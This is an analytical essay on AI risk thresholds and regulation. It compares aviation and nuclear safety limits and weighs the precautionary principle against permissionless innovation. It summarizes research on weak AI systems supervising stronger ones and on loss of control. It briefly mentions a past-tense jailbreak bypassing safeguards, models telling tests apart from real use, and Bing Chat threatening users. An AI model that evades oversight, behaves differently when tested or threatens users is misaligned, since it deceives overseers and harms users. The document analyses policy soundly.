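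The nuclear record is also less perfect than one would expect from the numbers. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima badly damaged five cores. That is one core per 4,000 reactor-years, a rate two and a half times the American benchmark, although four of the five reactors were outside the United States. The American regulator, the NRC, is also relaxing some of its rules. It has proposed removing what its chair, Ho Nieh, called "unnecessary conservatism". It also wants to drop the requirement to keep radiation as low as is reasonably achievable, a standard similar to ALARP, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation ‘as low as is reasonably achievable’*. Nieh denied that this would lower the standard for safety.

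### From a rate to a number of accidents

A limit per hour or per reactor means little until it is multiplied by how much the technology is used. The table does this with round figures.

| Limit | Assumed use in a year | Expected events in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, one failure condition: 1 in a billion flight hours | 50 million flight hours | 0.05 (one in 20 years) |
| Aircraft, 100 such conditions: 1 in 10 million flight hours | 50 million flight hours | 5 |
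| Reactor core damage: 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | 100 reactors | 0.01 (one in 100 years) |
| Large early release: 1 in 100,000 reactor-years | 100 reactors | 0.001 (one in 1,000 years) |
| AI assistant held to the aircraft limit for one failure condition | 36.5 billion hours | 36.5 |

Airliners have far fewer than the five disasters a year in the second row, partly because few designs come close to having 100 catastrophic failure conditions that each just meet the limit. The last row assumes that 500 million people each use the assistant for 12 minutes a day, or 100 million hours a day in total. A limit that allows one event in 20 years for the aircraft would allow about 36 a year for the assistant, from just one type of failure. To allow the assistant only one event in 20 years, the limit would have to be about 1.4 events per trillion hours. A regulator who wants aviation's results from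 a widely used model therefore has to limit the total risk from all its copies, because aviation's hourly limit would be far too lax.

### A ceiling for AI catastrophe

The nuclear goal can be turned into a limit of this kind. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. Keeping that risk within 0.1% of the ordinary risk of accidental death would limit the chance of catastrophe from all AI systems together to about one in two million a year. If ten developers shared that limit equally, each would be allowed one in 20 million. Many people would want a lower limit, because this one treats the death of everyone at once as no worse than the same number of separate deaths. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee suggested giving extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. Under that formula,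 1,000 deaths in one accident count as much as about 4,000 separate deaths.

The physicist Max Tegmark prefers a precedent from the Manhattan Project. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton told her that he would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of destroying the earth had exceeded about three in a million. In 2025 Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system before they build one. He called this probability the *Compton constant*.

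In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Tegmark and colleagues tried to estimate the Compton constant by studying four games in which a weaker AI system tries to supervise a stronger one. They estimated that when the stronger system was far enough ahead to win about ten contests in eleven, supervision would succeed 52% of the time in the most favorable game and 9% in the least favorable. Tegmark put the Compton constant at about 90%. That is 300,000 times Compton's limit, so the estimate could be far too high and still support his conclusion. But the games only measure whether supervision fails, and most of the disagreement is about whether a system that escaped supervision would go on to do anything catastrophic.

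This gap illustrates a wider objection, that there is no agreed model of how AI would cause a catastrophe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants raised it at a meeting of AI developers, officials, and experts from aviation and nuclear power. Frontier models have many uses, little accident history and constant changes, so their risks are hard to estimate. Raman and colleagues also warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may span a very broad range instead of giving a clear line.

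The range can be wide enough to make a ceiling useless. Suppose analysts estimate the yearly chance of a biological attack with a model's help by multiplying four probabilities: that someone tries, that they get past the safeguards, that the model's advice makes the difference, and that the attack works. If the best estimate is one in a million but each factor could be ten times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from one in ten billion to one in 100. The errors would probably partly cancel, but even a hundredfold error either way leaves a range from one in 100 million to one in 10,000. A ceiling of one in two million falls inside both ranges, so the analysts couldn't tell whether the model meets it.

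Some participants at the meeting replied, correctly, that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it, but numerical thresholds became useful only later. The first commercial American reactor opened in 1957, the first method for estimating the whole risk of a reactor came in 1975, and the safety goals followed in 1986. Until they had the method, regulators assumed severe accidents and required designs that could contain them. The history therefore supports strict safeguards on a new technology better than it supports a numerical limit. In 2024, Leonie Koessler and colleagues similarly advised AI companies to decide how much risk is tolerable, but to use the answer mainly to set capability thresholds, which testers can check more reliably.

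### Proof instead of estimates

Some researchers hope to avoid the problem of estimating risk by proving that a system is safe. Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this case in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Finding a mathematical proof can be extremely hard, but checking one takes only a short, simple program. People could ask a powerful AI system to write software along with a proof that it meets their requirements, and run the software only if the checker accepts the proof. They would not have to trust the AI system, because a correct checker rejects any invalid proof, however capable the system that wrote it.

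In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a broader three-part framework for systems that act in the physical world. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes, and produces a certificate that others can inspect.

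For an AI system that controls insulin pumps, the world model would be a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, with ranges wide enough to cover different patients. The specification might limit the chance of dangerously low blood sugar to one in a million per patient per year. The verifier would have to show that the controller stays within this limit for every patient the equations allow, including kinds of patients who were never in a trial.

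The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Suppose the proof puts the risk at no more than one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the equations omit something important, such as a drug that changes how patients respond to insulin. In that case the proof promises nothing, so the most that anyone can guarantee is

0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1%.

Only a better world model, not a stronger proof, would change the answer much. Defenders of the proof can reply that it at least moves the doubt into assumptions that people can read and challenge, and that a monitor could detect when patients depart from the model and switch them to a simple backup. This reply is good for insulin pumps but much weaker for a general-purpose assistant, because its world model would have to cover what millions of people do with its answers, and its specification would have to define harm.

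Progress since 2024 has been uneven. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a program under Dalrymple, aimed at applications such as electricity grids. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracy levels for tiny versions of the kind of neural network behind frontier models. The tiny networks only had to pick the largest of a few numbers. Even for this task, small irregularities with no simple explanation made it hard to find proofs that were both short and informative.

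AI systems have become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check, so the part of the plan that seemed most futuristic in 2023 now looks practical for much ordinary software. World models and specifications have advanced much less. No developer has released a frontier model with a certificate of this kind, and it is hard to say what one should guarantee.

### A high bar or a permanent ban?

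In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Tegmark helped to found, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It does not set a numerical standard or require a mathematical proof.

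The first condition sets a demanding standard of proof but doesn't specify how safe the system must be. The second requires public consent, so the public could reject a system that every expert considered safe. The prohibition would not cover robotaxis or today's chatbots. It would apply earlier than a rule about deployment, because people who fear losing control of such a system think that building and testing it could also be dangerous.

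Critics object that conditions like these amount to a permanent ban, because a determined minority of scientists could prevent a consensus indefinitely and no test could show that an unprecedented system has less than a one-in-two-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Supporters answer that the difficulty comes from the technology, not the rule. If developers cannot show that the risk is low, nobody knows that it is low, and the people who would bear it have no reason to accept it. This answer is strong when the possible harm is human extinction, but weaker when the harm is limited and the benefits are large, because a rule that nobody can satisfy then blocks safe and dangerous systems alike. Supporters therefore need to say which systems the rule covers, as the signatories did.

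People who call for near-perfect safety before deployment also need to say whether any evidence would satisfy them. In a poll of American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should either wait until it is proven safe or never exist. Those two groups would disagree about what to do if it were proven safe. People who would never allow it may want zero risk, as the strongest versions of the precautionary principle do, or they may object for reasons unrelated to safety. People who would accept a risk of one in two million support a ban only because nobody can yet show that a system's risk is that low. They have good reason to fund research that might change this, and to allow systems that are simple enough to verify.

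## The case for erring toward caution when data are scarce

A regulator can favor caution without asking for near-perfect safety. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 several AI developers, including Anthropic, released new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models were dangerous, but the developers used more protection than they would have if the tests had been reassuring.

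The reasoning behind such a choice has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The evidence cannot yet settle whether the system is acceptable.
2. A *wrongful permission*, which allows a system that is in fact unacceptable, could do much more harm than a *wrongful ban*, which blocks or delays one that is acceptable.
3. Some protective measure is available at a cost in proportion to the threat.
4. The regulator should therefore protect people now, and relax the protection as evidence arrives.

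Critics dispute different parts of this argument. Some deny the first premise because they think there is already enough evidence. A taxi company with a long driverless record may believe it has proved its cars safe, while Tegmark thinks the danger of superintelligence is already clear enough to justify a prohibition. Kalra and Groves would deny the second premise for self-driving cars, since delay led to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths in many of their scenarios. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein challenges the third in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), because precautions carry their own risks. Someone who accepts all three premises can still doubt the last step, since governments may find it easier to impose a restriction than to lift it, and a restriction may prevent people from gaining the experience that would justify lifting it.

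The conclusion that we should err toward caution is provisional and compatible with a modest safety target. Suppose a city will accept any driverless taxi that it is 90% sure is at least as safe as a careful human driver. A new company's cars have driven so little that the city is only 60% sure. It lets the company run 100 cars, and announces that it will remove the limit if further driving raises its confidence to 90% and withdraw permission if its confidence falls below 30%. The safety target stays the same throughout, and cars that pass may still kill people about as often as careful drivers do.

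The announcement matters as much as the limit, because if the city never said what would persuade it, the company could not know which evidence to collect, and a temporary limit could last indefinitely. The choice of precaution also matters, because allowing 100 cars on the road produces far more evidence than a total ban.

### Three strengths of the precautionary principle

People who make this argument often appeal to the precautionary principle, which developed from German environmental policy of the 1970s. Sunstein notes that by 2003 at least 14 international documents contained some version of it. These versions differ so much that two people who endorse the principle can disagree about almost every case.

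Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in 1992 as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under Principle 15, governments facing a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" cannot use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. They may still decline to act for other reasons, such as expense, and Principle 15 does not change who bears the burden of proof.

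Six years later the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American organization, helped convene 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at Wingspread, a conference venue in Wisconsin. Their statement, in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), is a strong version of the principle. It calls for precautions against any activity that "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if scientists have not fully established some cause-and-effect relationships. It does not require the threat to be serious or irreversible, or the precautions to be cost-effective. It also puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent "rather than the public".

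Super-strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until the evidence rules out harm. Sunstein quotes the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982, under which activities should not proceed when their "potential adverse effects are not fully understood". He also quotes Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, who told a Senate subcommittee in 2002 that the principle requires preventing a risky activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

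| Version | Trigger | Response | A chatbot that might help poisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Threat of serious or irreversible damage | Uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection | The government can require filters without waiting for proof of harm |
| Strong | Threat of harm to health or the environment | Take precautions, and put the burden of proof on the developer | The developer faces restrictions until it shows that the chatbot is safe enough |
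| Super-strong | Effects that nobody fully understands | Stop until the evidence rules out harm | The chatbot stays off the market until its developer proves that no poisoner could benefit |

The line between the last two rows depends on what the developer has to prove. Good evidence might satisfy the regulator if the developer only has to show that the chatbot adds little to what a poisoner could find in a library. But the strong version becomes super-strong if the developer has to show that nobody will ever come to harm, because that is impossible to prove.

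Versions also differ in the measures they call for. The law professor Richard Stewart, whose scheme Sunstein reproduces, distinguished four. Under the mildest, regulators may act despite uncertainty. Under the second, they keep an activity some margin below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. Under the third, they require the best available technology, and under the fourth, they prohibit the activity, in both cases unless its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk. Sunstein adds that a government could instead require companies to disclose what they know about a risk, which costs much less than a prohibition.

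Few people oppose the weak version of the precautionary principle. Sunstein calls it a truism, but a useful one, because people sometimes demand certainty before they will spend anything. In one poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

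Some lawyers think governments already have a duty to take precautions against AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. They conclude that the human right to life obliges states to regulate AI's potential existential risk. Even if they are right, a government would still have to choose among measures ranging from a warning label to a ban.

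### When every option carries a risk

Sunstein objects mainly to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which he takes to require regulation of any possible risk to people or nature, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He accepts that the risk must be scientifically plausible, but thinks this threshold is low. He argues that such a rule forbids every option, including regulation.

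An AI model that reads breast scans may miss cancers that a radiologist would have caught, and a radiologist may miss cancers that the model would have caught. Using the model and banning it therefore both threaten human health, so a rule against every threat to human health forbids both. The rule also forbids a small trial, because a trial would expose some patients to the model's errors and leave the rest exposed to the radiologists' errors.

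Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice only some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing out on something better, they worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and they neglect the side effects of regulation. Governments are selective too. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has been more cautious about mad cow disease in beef and donated blood. A government that believes it follows the precautionary principle everywhere may not have noticed the risks it accepts.

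In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, the legal scholar Noah Sachs replies that the strong principle is meant to shift the burden of proof, so that companies research the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt. It doesn't require eliminating all risk or ignoring trade-offs. Shifting the burden removes the paralysis because the product is restricted by default until its maker produces the evidence. It also gives the work to the party best placed to do it, since the maker of the scan-reading model has the model, the test results and the money for a trial, all of which patients lack.

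But a default needs a justification when the alternative is dangerous too. The default here favors radiologists, who did not have to prove they were better than the model before they started work. Shifting the burden of proof to the maker also helps least when data are scarcest, because then even the maker of a safe product cannot meet it. Sachs's argument works well for the scan-reader, whose maker could run a trial in a few months. For a frontier model whose worst effects nobody knows how to test, regulators need further guidance about which restrictions do more good than harm.

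### Gardiner and the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered such guidance in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He limited the principle to situations where it makes sense to use *maximin*, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein quotes one of Gardiner's examples in *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), in which a person must choose between two options. With the first, the person will either receive $100 or get shot, and with the second, either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, the person should choose the second. The first might be better if the chance of getting shot were one in ten million, but the person has no idea what the chance is.

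Gardiner took his conditions for using maximin from the political philosopher John Rawls. Maximin is reasonable when nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, the people choosing care little about what they give up by playing safe, and the riskier option could lead to an outcome they could hardly accept. Gardiner added that the feared outcome must be realistic. Hopster notes that other philosophers require this too, and one calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement".

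The conditions fit some decisions about frontier models well. Suppose a developer has tested a new model and cannot rule out that it would help a novice make a dangerous virus. The developer can publish the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model works, so that anyone can run and modify a copy. Or it can offer the model only through its own servers, where it can filter requests. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely publication is to lead to an epidemic, and an epidemic would be unacceptable. The threat is realistic enough to count because testing did not exclude it.

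It is harder to say whether people would care little about the loss. Most users would get much the same answers from the hosted model, but researchers and small companies would lose the freedom to study and adapt it. Bengio and colleagues describe the benefits of open weights as significant, particularly for people with fewer resources. If a slightly older model with published weights would serve most of their purposes, the condition roughly holds and the developer should keep the new weights to itself. A ban on all frontier models would easily fail the condition, because people would lose far more.

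Sunstein objects in *'We simply do not know'* that Gardiner's version risks being trivial, because people should obviously avoid a possible catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so. The hard cases are those in which they must give up a lot, and he thinks eliminating the worst-case scenarios for AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A society that faced 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability might also spend so much on preventing the first that it had nothing left for dangers it knew to be likely.

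His own proposal is a rough comparison that needs no probabilities. The regulator asks how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Allowing a technology might bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. A regulator following maximin would ban it to avoid the loss, but a country can absorb a $10 million loss, so a ban would be foolish. If the worst case were millions of deaths and the best case a slightly more convenient chatbot, the same comparison would favor a ban.

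Regulators can sometimes decide with only partial knowledge. In another of Sunstein's examples, a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, so it is worthwhile even at the bottom of the range. Sunstein thinks that complete ignorance of probabilities is rare in regulation, and that analysts can usually give at least a range. Yet Sunstein, one of the best-known critics of the precautionary principle, ends *‘We simply do not know’* by accepting strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among the examples. His conclusion is close to the argument from scarce data.

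Gardiner's first condition, that the probabilities be unknown, makes the case for caution depend strangely on forecasters. If they agreed that publishing the weights had a 2% chance of causing an epidemic, maximin would no longer apply, although most people would still think 2% far too high. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) offers a better basis for caution, *risk-avoidance*, which means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when their probabilities are known. A cautious developer could then keep the weights private for the same reason before and after the forecast.

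### Steel's tests

The philosopher Daniel Steel addressed the paralysis objection more directly in a 2015 book on the precautionary principle. He treats a precautionary rule as having three adjustable parts: how serious the possible harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what precaution follows. A regulator sets these parts for each case, and the result must be proportionate to the threat. Steel divides proportionality into two tests. *Consistency* means the rule used to justify a precaution must not also condemn it. *Efficiency* means the regulator should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the first test.

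Suppose a city proposes to ban any form of transport that could plausibly kill someone, and applies the rule to driverless taxis. Passengers would then return to human drivers, who certainly kill people, so the rule would have to ban them too and fails the test of consistency. Sunstein's paralysis arises here because the city set the threshold for harm so low that every option crosses it.

The city could raise the rule's threshold to harm that would overwhelm its hospitals, and require a plausible mechanism for that harm. A fault in software shared by 10,000 taxis would meet that requirement. The city might respond by making the company send each update to 500 taxis for a week before the other 9,500 receive it. A few passengers might come to harm while traveling with human drivers or older software in the meantime, but the delay could not plausibly injure thousands of people in an evening.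 The rule therefore supports the precaution without also forbidding it. The rule would also allow a limit of 500 taxis in total, but if that limit protected people no better against faulty updates, the staged updates would be more efficient because they cost the company and its passengers much less. The limit would be worth its extra cost only if the city also feared faults that a week's driving would not reveal.

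A critic can object that the city chose its threshold to get the answer it wanted. The consistency test makes this harder but not impossible, since the same threshold applies to the taxi and to the precaution. Under the European Commission's 2000 guidelines, as Sunstein describes them, precautions should also be consistent with similar measures already taken and based on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. A city that worries about faults shared across its taxis should therefore check what it does about faults shared across its traffic lights.

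### The evidence dilemma

People who argue for caution when data are scarce promise to relax restrictions as evidence arrives, but with frontier models the evidence may arrive too late to be of use. Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on more than 100 experts, call this problem the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers therefore risk imposing useless or even harmful rules if they act early, and leaving society exposed if they wait.

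Some of the delay comes from the technology. Bengio and colleagues describe an *evaluation gap*: a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict its behavior afterwards. In one study, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models. Researchers have also bypassed safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so good behavior in a test is now weaker evidence.

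Data are also scarce for institutional reasons. Developers keep much of what they know about their training data and internal tests to themselves. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so outsiders cannot build their own copy to check a company's results. Major laws take years to write, while the best models improve noticeably from month to month. By the time researchers understand one model, many of its users may have moved to the next. Robotaxis have a milder form of this problem. A software update can make data from earlier miles less informative, but streets and collisions stay much the same.

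Acting too early is also a danger. Some rules single out models for strict treatment based on how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since found that they can make a model more capable by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which such a threshold does not count. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues more broadly that regulators built their frameworks for an earlier kind of AI, which found patterns in large datasets, and that rules for particular applications would suit models like ChatGPT better than general rules. This challenges the third premise, since a badly aimed precaution has drawbacks and little benefit.

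Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy, and the dilemma alone is not an argument for either caution or delay. But it does mean that governments can't assume waiting will settle the matter. If companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons to keep it private, a government can wait for years and learn very little.

### A dispute about evidence

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced AI models. He said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several of the state's members of Congress had opposed the bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that requiring strong evidence before regulating can be self-defeating, when that evidence will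 not appear without regulation.

Advocates of caution give several reasons why the existing evidence is lopsided. Companies disclose selectively. After Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise businesses against recording dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the records in court. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily count a model's openly insulting remarks, for example, but not its subtler prejudices. And a good record may be little help in predicting a disaster that has not happened before. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth.

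Casper and colleagues also point to industries that used uncertainty to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer, an opponent of action on climate change, called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action". S. J. Green, who as head of research at British American Tobacco had helped the company cast doubt on the dangers of smoking, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

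These cases show that a call for more evidence can be a tactic, but not that it usually is, because they come from debates in which the people raising the alarm turned out to be right. Supporters of worst-case reasoning once applied it to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and Sunstein remarks in *‘We simply do not know’* that those examples now look badly out of date. A regulator in 1965 had to judge the tobacco evidence without knowing whether the alarm would prove justified.

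Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers may do with their systems, and *process regulation* limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because these rules produce the missing knowledge.

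Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. Developers could have to register frontier models with the government, assess risks and let outsiders do the same, monitor models after release, and report serious incidents. Whistleblowers would receive legal protection. Courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would give the company a reason to take the paperwork seriously. By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the 15 objectives, and Britain and the United States met one each. Bengio and colleagues report that several jurisdictions, including the United States, have since begun to introduce safety disclosures, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

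Process rules are more burdensome than their supporters sometimes suggest. Casper and colleagues call the risk from a registration rule that covers too many companies practically negligible, which is fair if registering only means filling in a short form. An independent assessment is a greater burden. If developers must complete one before every release and there are few qualified assessors, the wait amounts to a temporary ban on releases.

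One of the main works that Casper and colleagues criticized was a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues called its milestones too vague to use and complained that five of the authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The article's website later included an acknowledgement of unlisted affiliations but did not name them.

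Bommasani and a larger group published a more specific program in July 2025, this time disclosing their company ties. They want policymakers to judge AI by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to that of existing tools such as search engines. But they say governments should not put off acting while evidence is thin, and they too cite tobacco and fossil fuels as warnings. They would encourage testing before release, require large companies to publish more about their safety practices, and monitor harm after release. They would also legally protect independent researchers, who now risk losing their accounts or facing legal action if they try to defeat a model's safeguards to study them.

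The two camps agree on most of the rules that produce information. Bommasani's group also favors defenses that would be useful even if AI added no danger, such as stronger software security and controls on other steps toward a bioweapon, including the sale of biological materials. These measures largely avoid the evidence dilemma, because a government that adopts them will have little to regret if the fears about AI prove groundless.

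The remaining disagreement is about burdensome restrictions. Bommasani's group recommends *if-then protocols*, which set out in advance what a government will do if certain evidence appears. Optimists and pessimists can agree to the same rule because each side expects the evidence to support its view. But somebody still has to decide what happens before the evidence appears, or if it never does. One protocol might leave a model unrestricted unless tests show that it helps novices make weapons, and another might restrict it until tests show that it does not. When the tests are inconclusive, as they were for several models in 2025, the model stays unrestricted under the first protocol and restricted under the second.

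## The case for permitting by default, and what delay costs

When tests cannot settle whether a new AI model is dangerous, some people would let its developer release it. They expect most new technologies to do far more good than harm, and they doubt that governments can pick out the exceptions in advance. The policy analyst Adam Thierer calls this approach *permissionless innovation*. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), he argues that the law should treat an innovation as innocent until its critics prove otherwise.

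Thierer objects to precaution mainly because its costs are hard to see. Supporters of self-driving cars say the same about the road deaths that precaution fails to prevent, but they can estimate how many lives a safer car would save. The benefits of a product that nobody has designed are as speculative as many of the dangers Thierer wants critics to prove.

Castro and McLaughlin (2019) call their version of this view the *innovation principle* in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. They argue that the great majority of innovations benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks, so governments should encourage them and deal with specific problems as they occur. They particularly dislike "Mother may I?" rules, which make a company ask permission before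 it starts. San Francisco, for example, charged more than $1,400 for a permit to run a single delivery robot. The permit lasted 180 days, and the company could extend it only for another 180.

Much of the theory behind this view comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people often can't tell in advance which choice is safe because the same objects and practices bring both safety and danger. AEI's *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024) applies his ideas to SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, and criticizes the bill for assuming that a government committee could choose the right safeguards. Wildavsky also thought that a system can adapt to new dangers only if its parts are free to take risks, so AEI concludes that open-source AI should be central to safety policy. This argument is persuasive as long as a failure stays within one part of the system, but it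 may not stay there if thousands of people have already copied a dangerous model.

### Weak and strong innovation principles

The weak innovation principle requires a regulator to consider how a rule would affect innovation before adopting it. The strong version allows an innovation unless somebody shows it would cause serious harm.

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, but nobody has tried the model on real patients. Under the weak principle, the regulator must consider the patients who would wait longer without the model, but may still insist on a trial. Under the strong principle, the hospital can start immediately, because nobody can show that an untried system causes serious harm.

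A government can follow the weak innovation principle and the weak precautionary principle at the same time. The Rio Declaration calls only for cost-effective precautions, and whether a precaution is cost-effective depends partly on how much innovation it prevents. The strong versions of the two principles do conflict, because they put the burden of proof on opposite sides.

Few people hold the strong innovation principle without exceptions. Castro and McLaughlin accept the precautionary principle for nuclear power, where a mistake can be catastrophic, and they think it legitimate to regulate self-driving cars for safety. Thierer would reserve the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". Taken literally, the "or" means a harm need meet only one of these conditions, so the list covers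 every car, because cars directly threaten life and limb. If a harm had to meet every condition, the list would leave out an engineered epidemic that was catastrophic but improbable.

Frontier models also challenge the premise that the risks of innovation are modest and reversible. In 2019 Castro and McLaughlin dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as nonsense, quoting a technology executive who thought a scientist was as likely to build a murderous AI as to build the space station from Lego by accident. By 2025 several leading developers were adding safeguards because they could not rule out that their own models would help novices make biological weapons. Anyone who makes an exception for nuclear power has to explain why such models don't qualify for one too. A possible answer is that a reactor can melt down by itself, whereas a model can only help a malicious person, who still has to obtain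 the materials and make the weapon. That is a good reason to think a disaster is less likely, but a regulator still wouldn't know how likely it is.

### What stricter drug approval cost

Medicine provides the best-studied example of the harm delay can do. Since 1938, American law had required evidence that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress also required evidence that new drugs worked. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the number of innovative new drugs fell from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year in the late 1960s. The time needed to develop one grew from a couple of years to most of a decade.

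In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how much of the decline the new law had caused. He assumed that companies spend more on research when the market for prescription drugs grows, and that this research produces new drugs two years later. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), from a website critical of the regulator, says this simple model matched the number of new drugs well until 1962. After that it predicted about 41 a year, far more than companies introduced, and Peltzman attributed the shortfall to the law. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, he concluded that the law had halved the number of new drugs without reducing the proportion that didn't work. He put the net cost at $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs would have prevented.

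Peltzman's estimate assumes that nothing else changed in 1962. But thalidomide frightened doctors and drug companies as well as Congress, so companies might have tested more and launched fewer drugs even without a new law. Chemists may also have been running out of easy discoveries. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) commented on the study in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*.

Another objection is that Peltzman valued drugs by what people were willing to buy. As Reason (1973) anticipated, a defender of the law can deny that consumers are able to judge whether a drug works. If they can't, his method counts a useless drug that sells well as a benefit. Policymakers gave studies of this kind an "exceedingly chilly reception", according to an essay from the Cato Institute.

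Peltzman measured the cost of adding proof of effectiveness to a system that already screened drugs for safety. Under the older law, American officials had kept thalidomide off the market. Even if Peltzman was right, his study is evidence against demanding too much proof, and it gives little support to a rule that lets companies sell products before answering questions about their safety.

Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* reaches a similar conclusion about speed from a more recent case, finding that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The regulator saved time while still having the vaccines tested in trials with tens of thousands of volunteers.

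Whether a trial is worth the wait depends on how many bad products it catches and how long they would otherwise stay in use. Suppose ten AI diagnostic tools are ready for sale. Eight would each save 200 lives a year, two would each kill 500 people a year, and a one-year trial would show which are which. The trial delays the good tools by a year, so 1,600 people die whom they would have saved. Without the trial, the bad tools kill 1,000 people a year until doctors notice. The trial therefore saves lives overall only if doctors would take more than about 19 months to notice.

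### Would approval work for frontier models?

Some people have proposed a regulator for AI like the one for drugs. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), a preliminary essay by a political scientist who has written a history of American drug regulation, examines what that would involve. Carpenter defines approval regulation as compulsory experiments combined with a veto. The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it.

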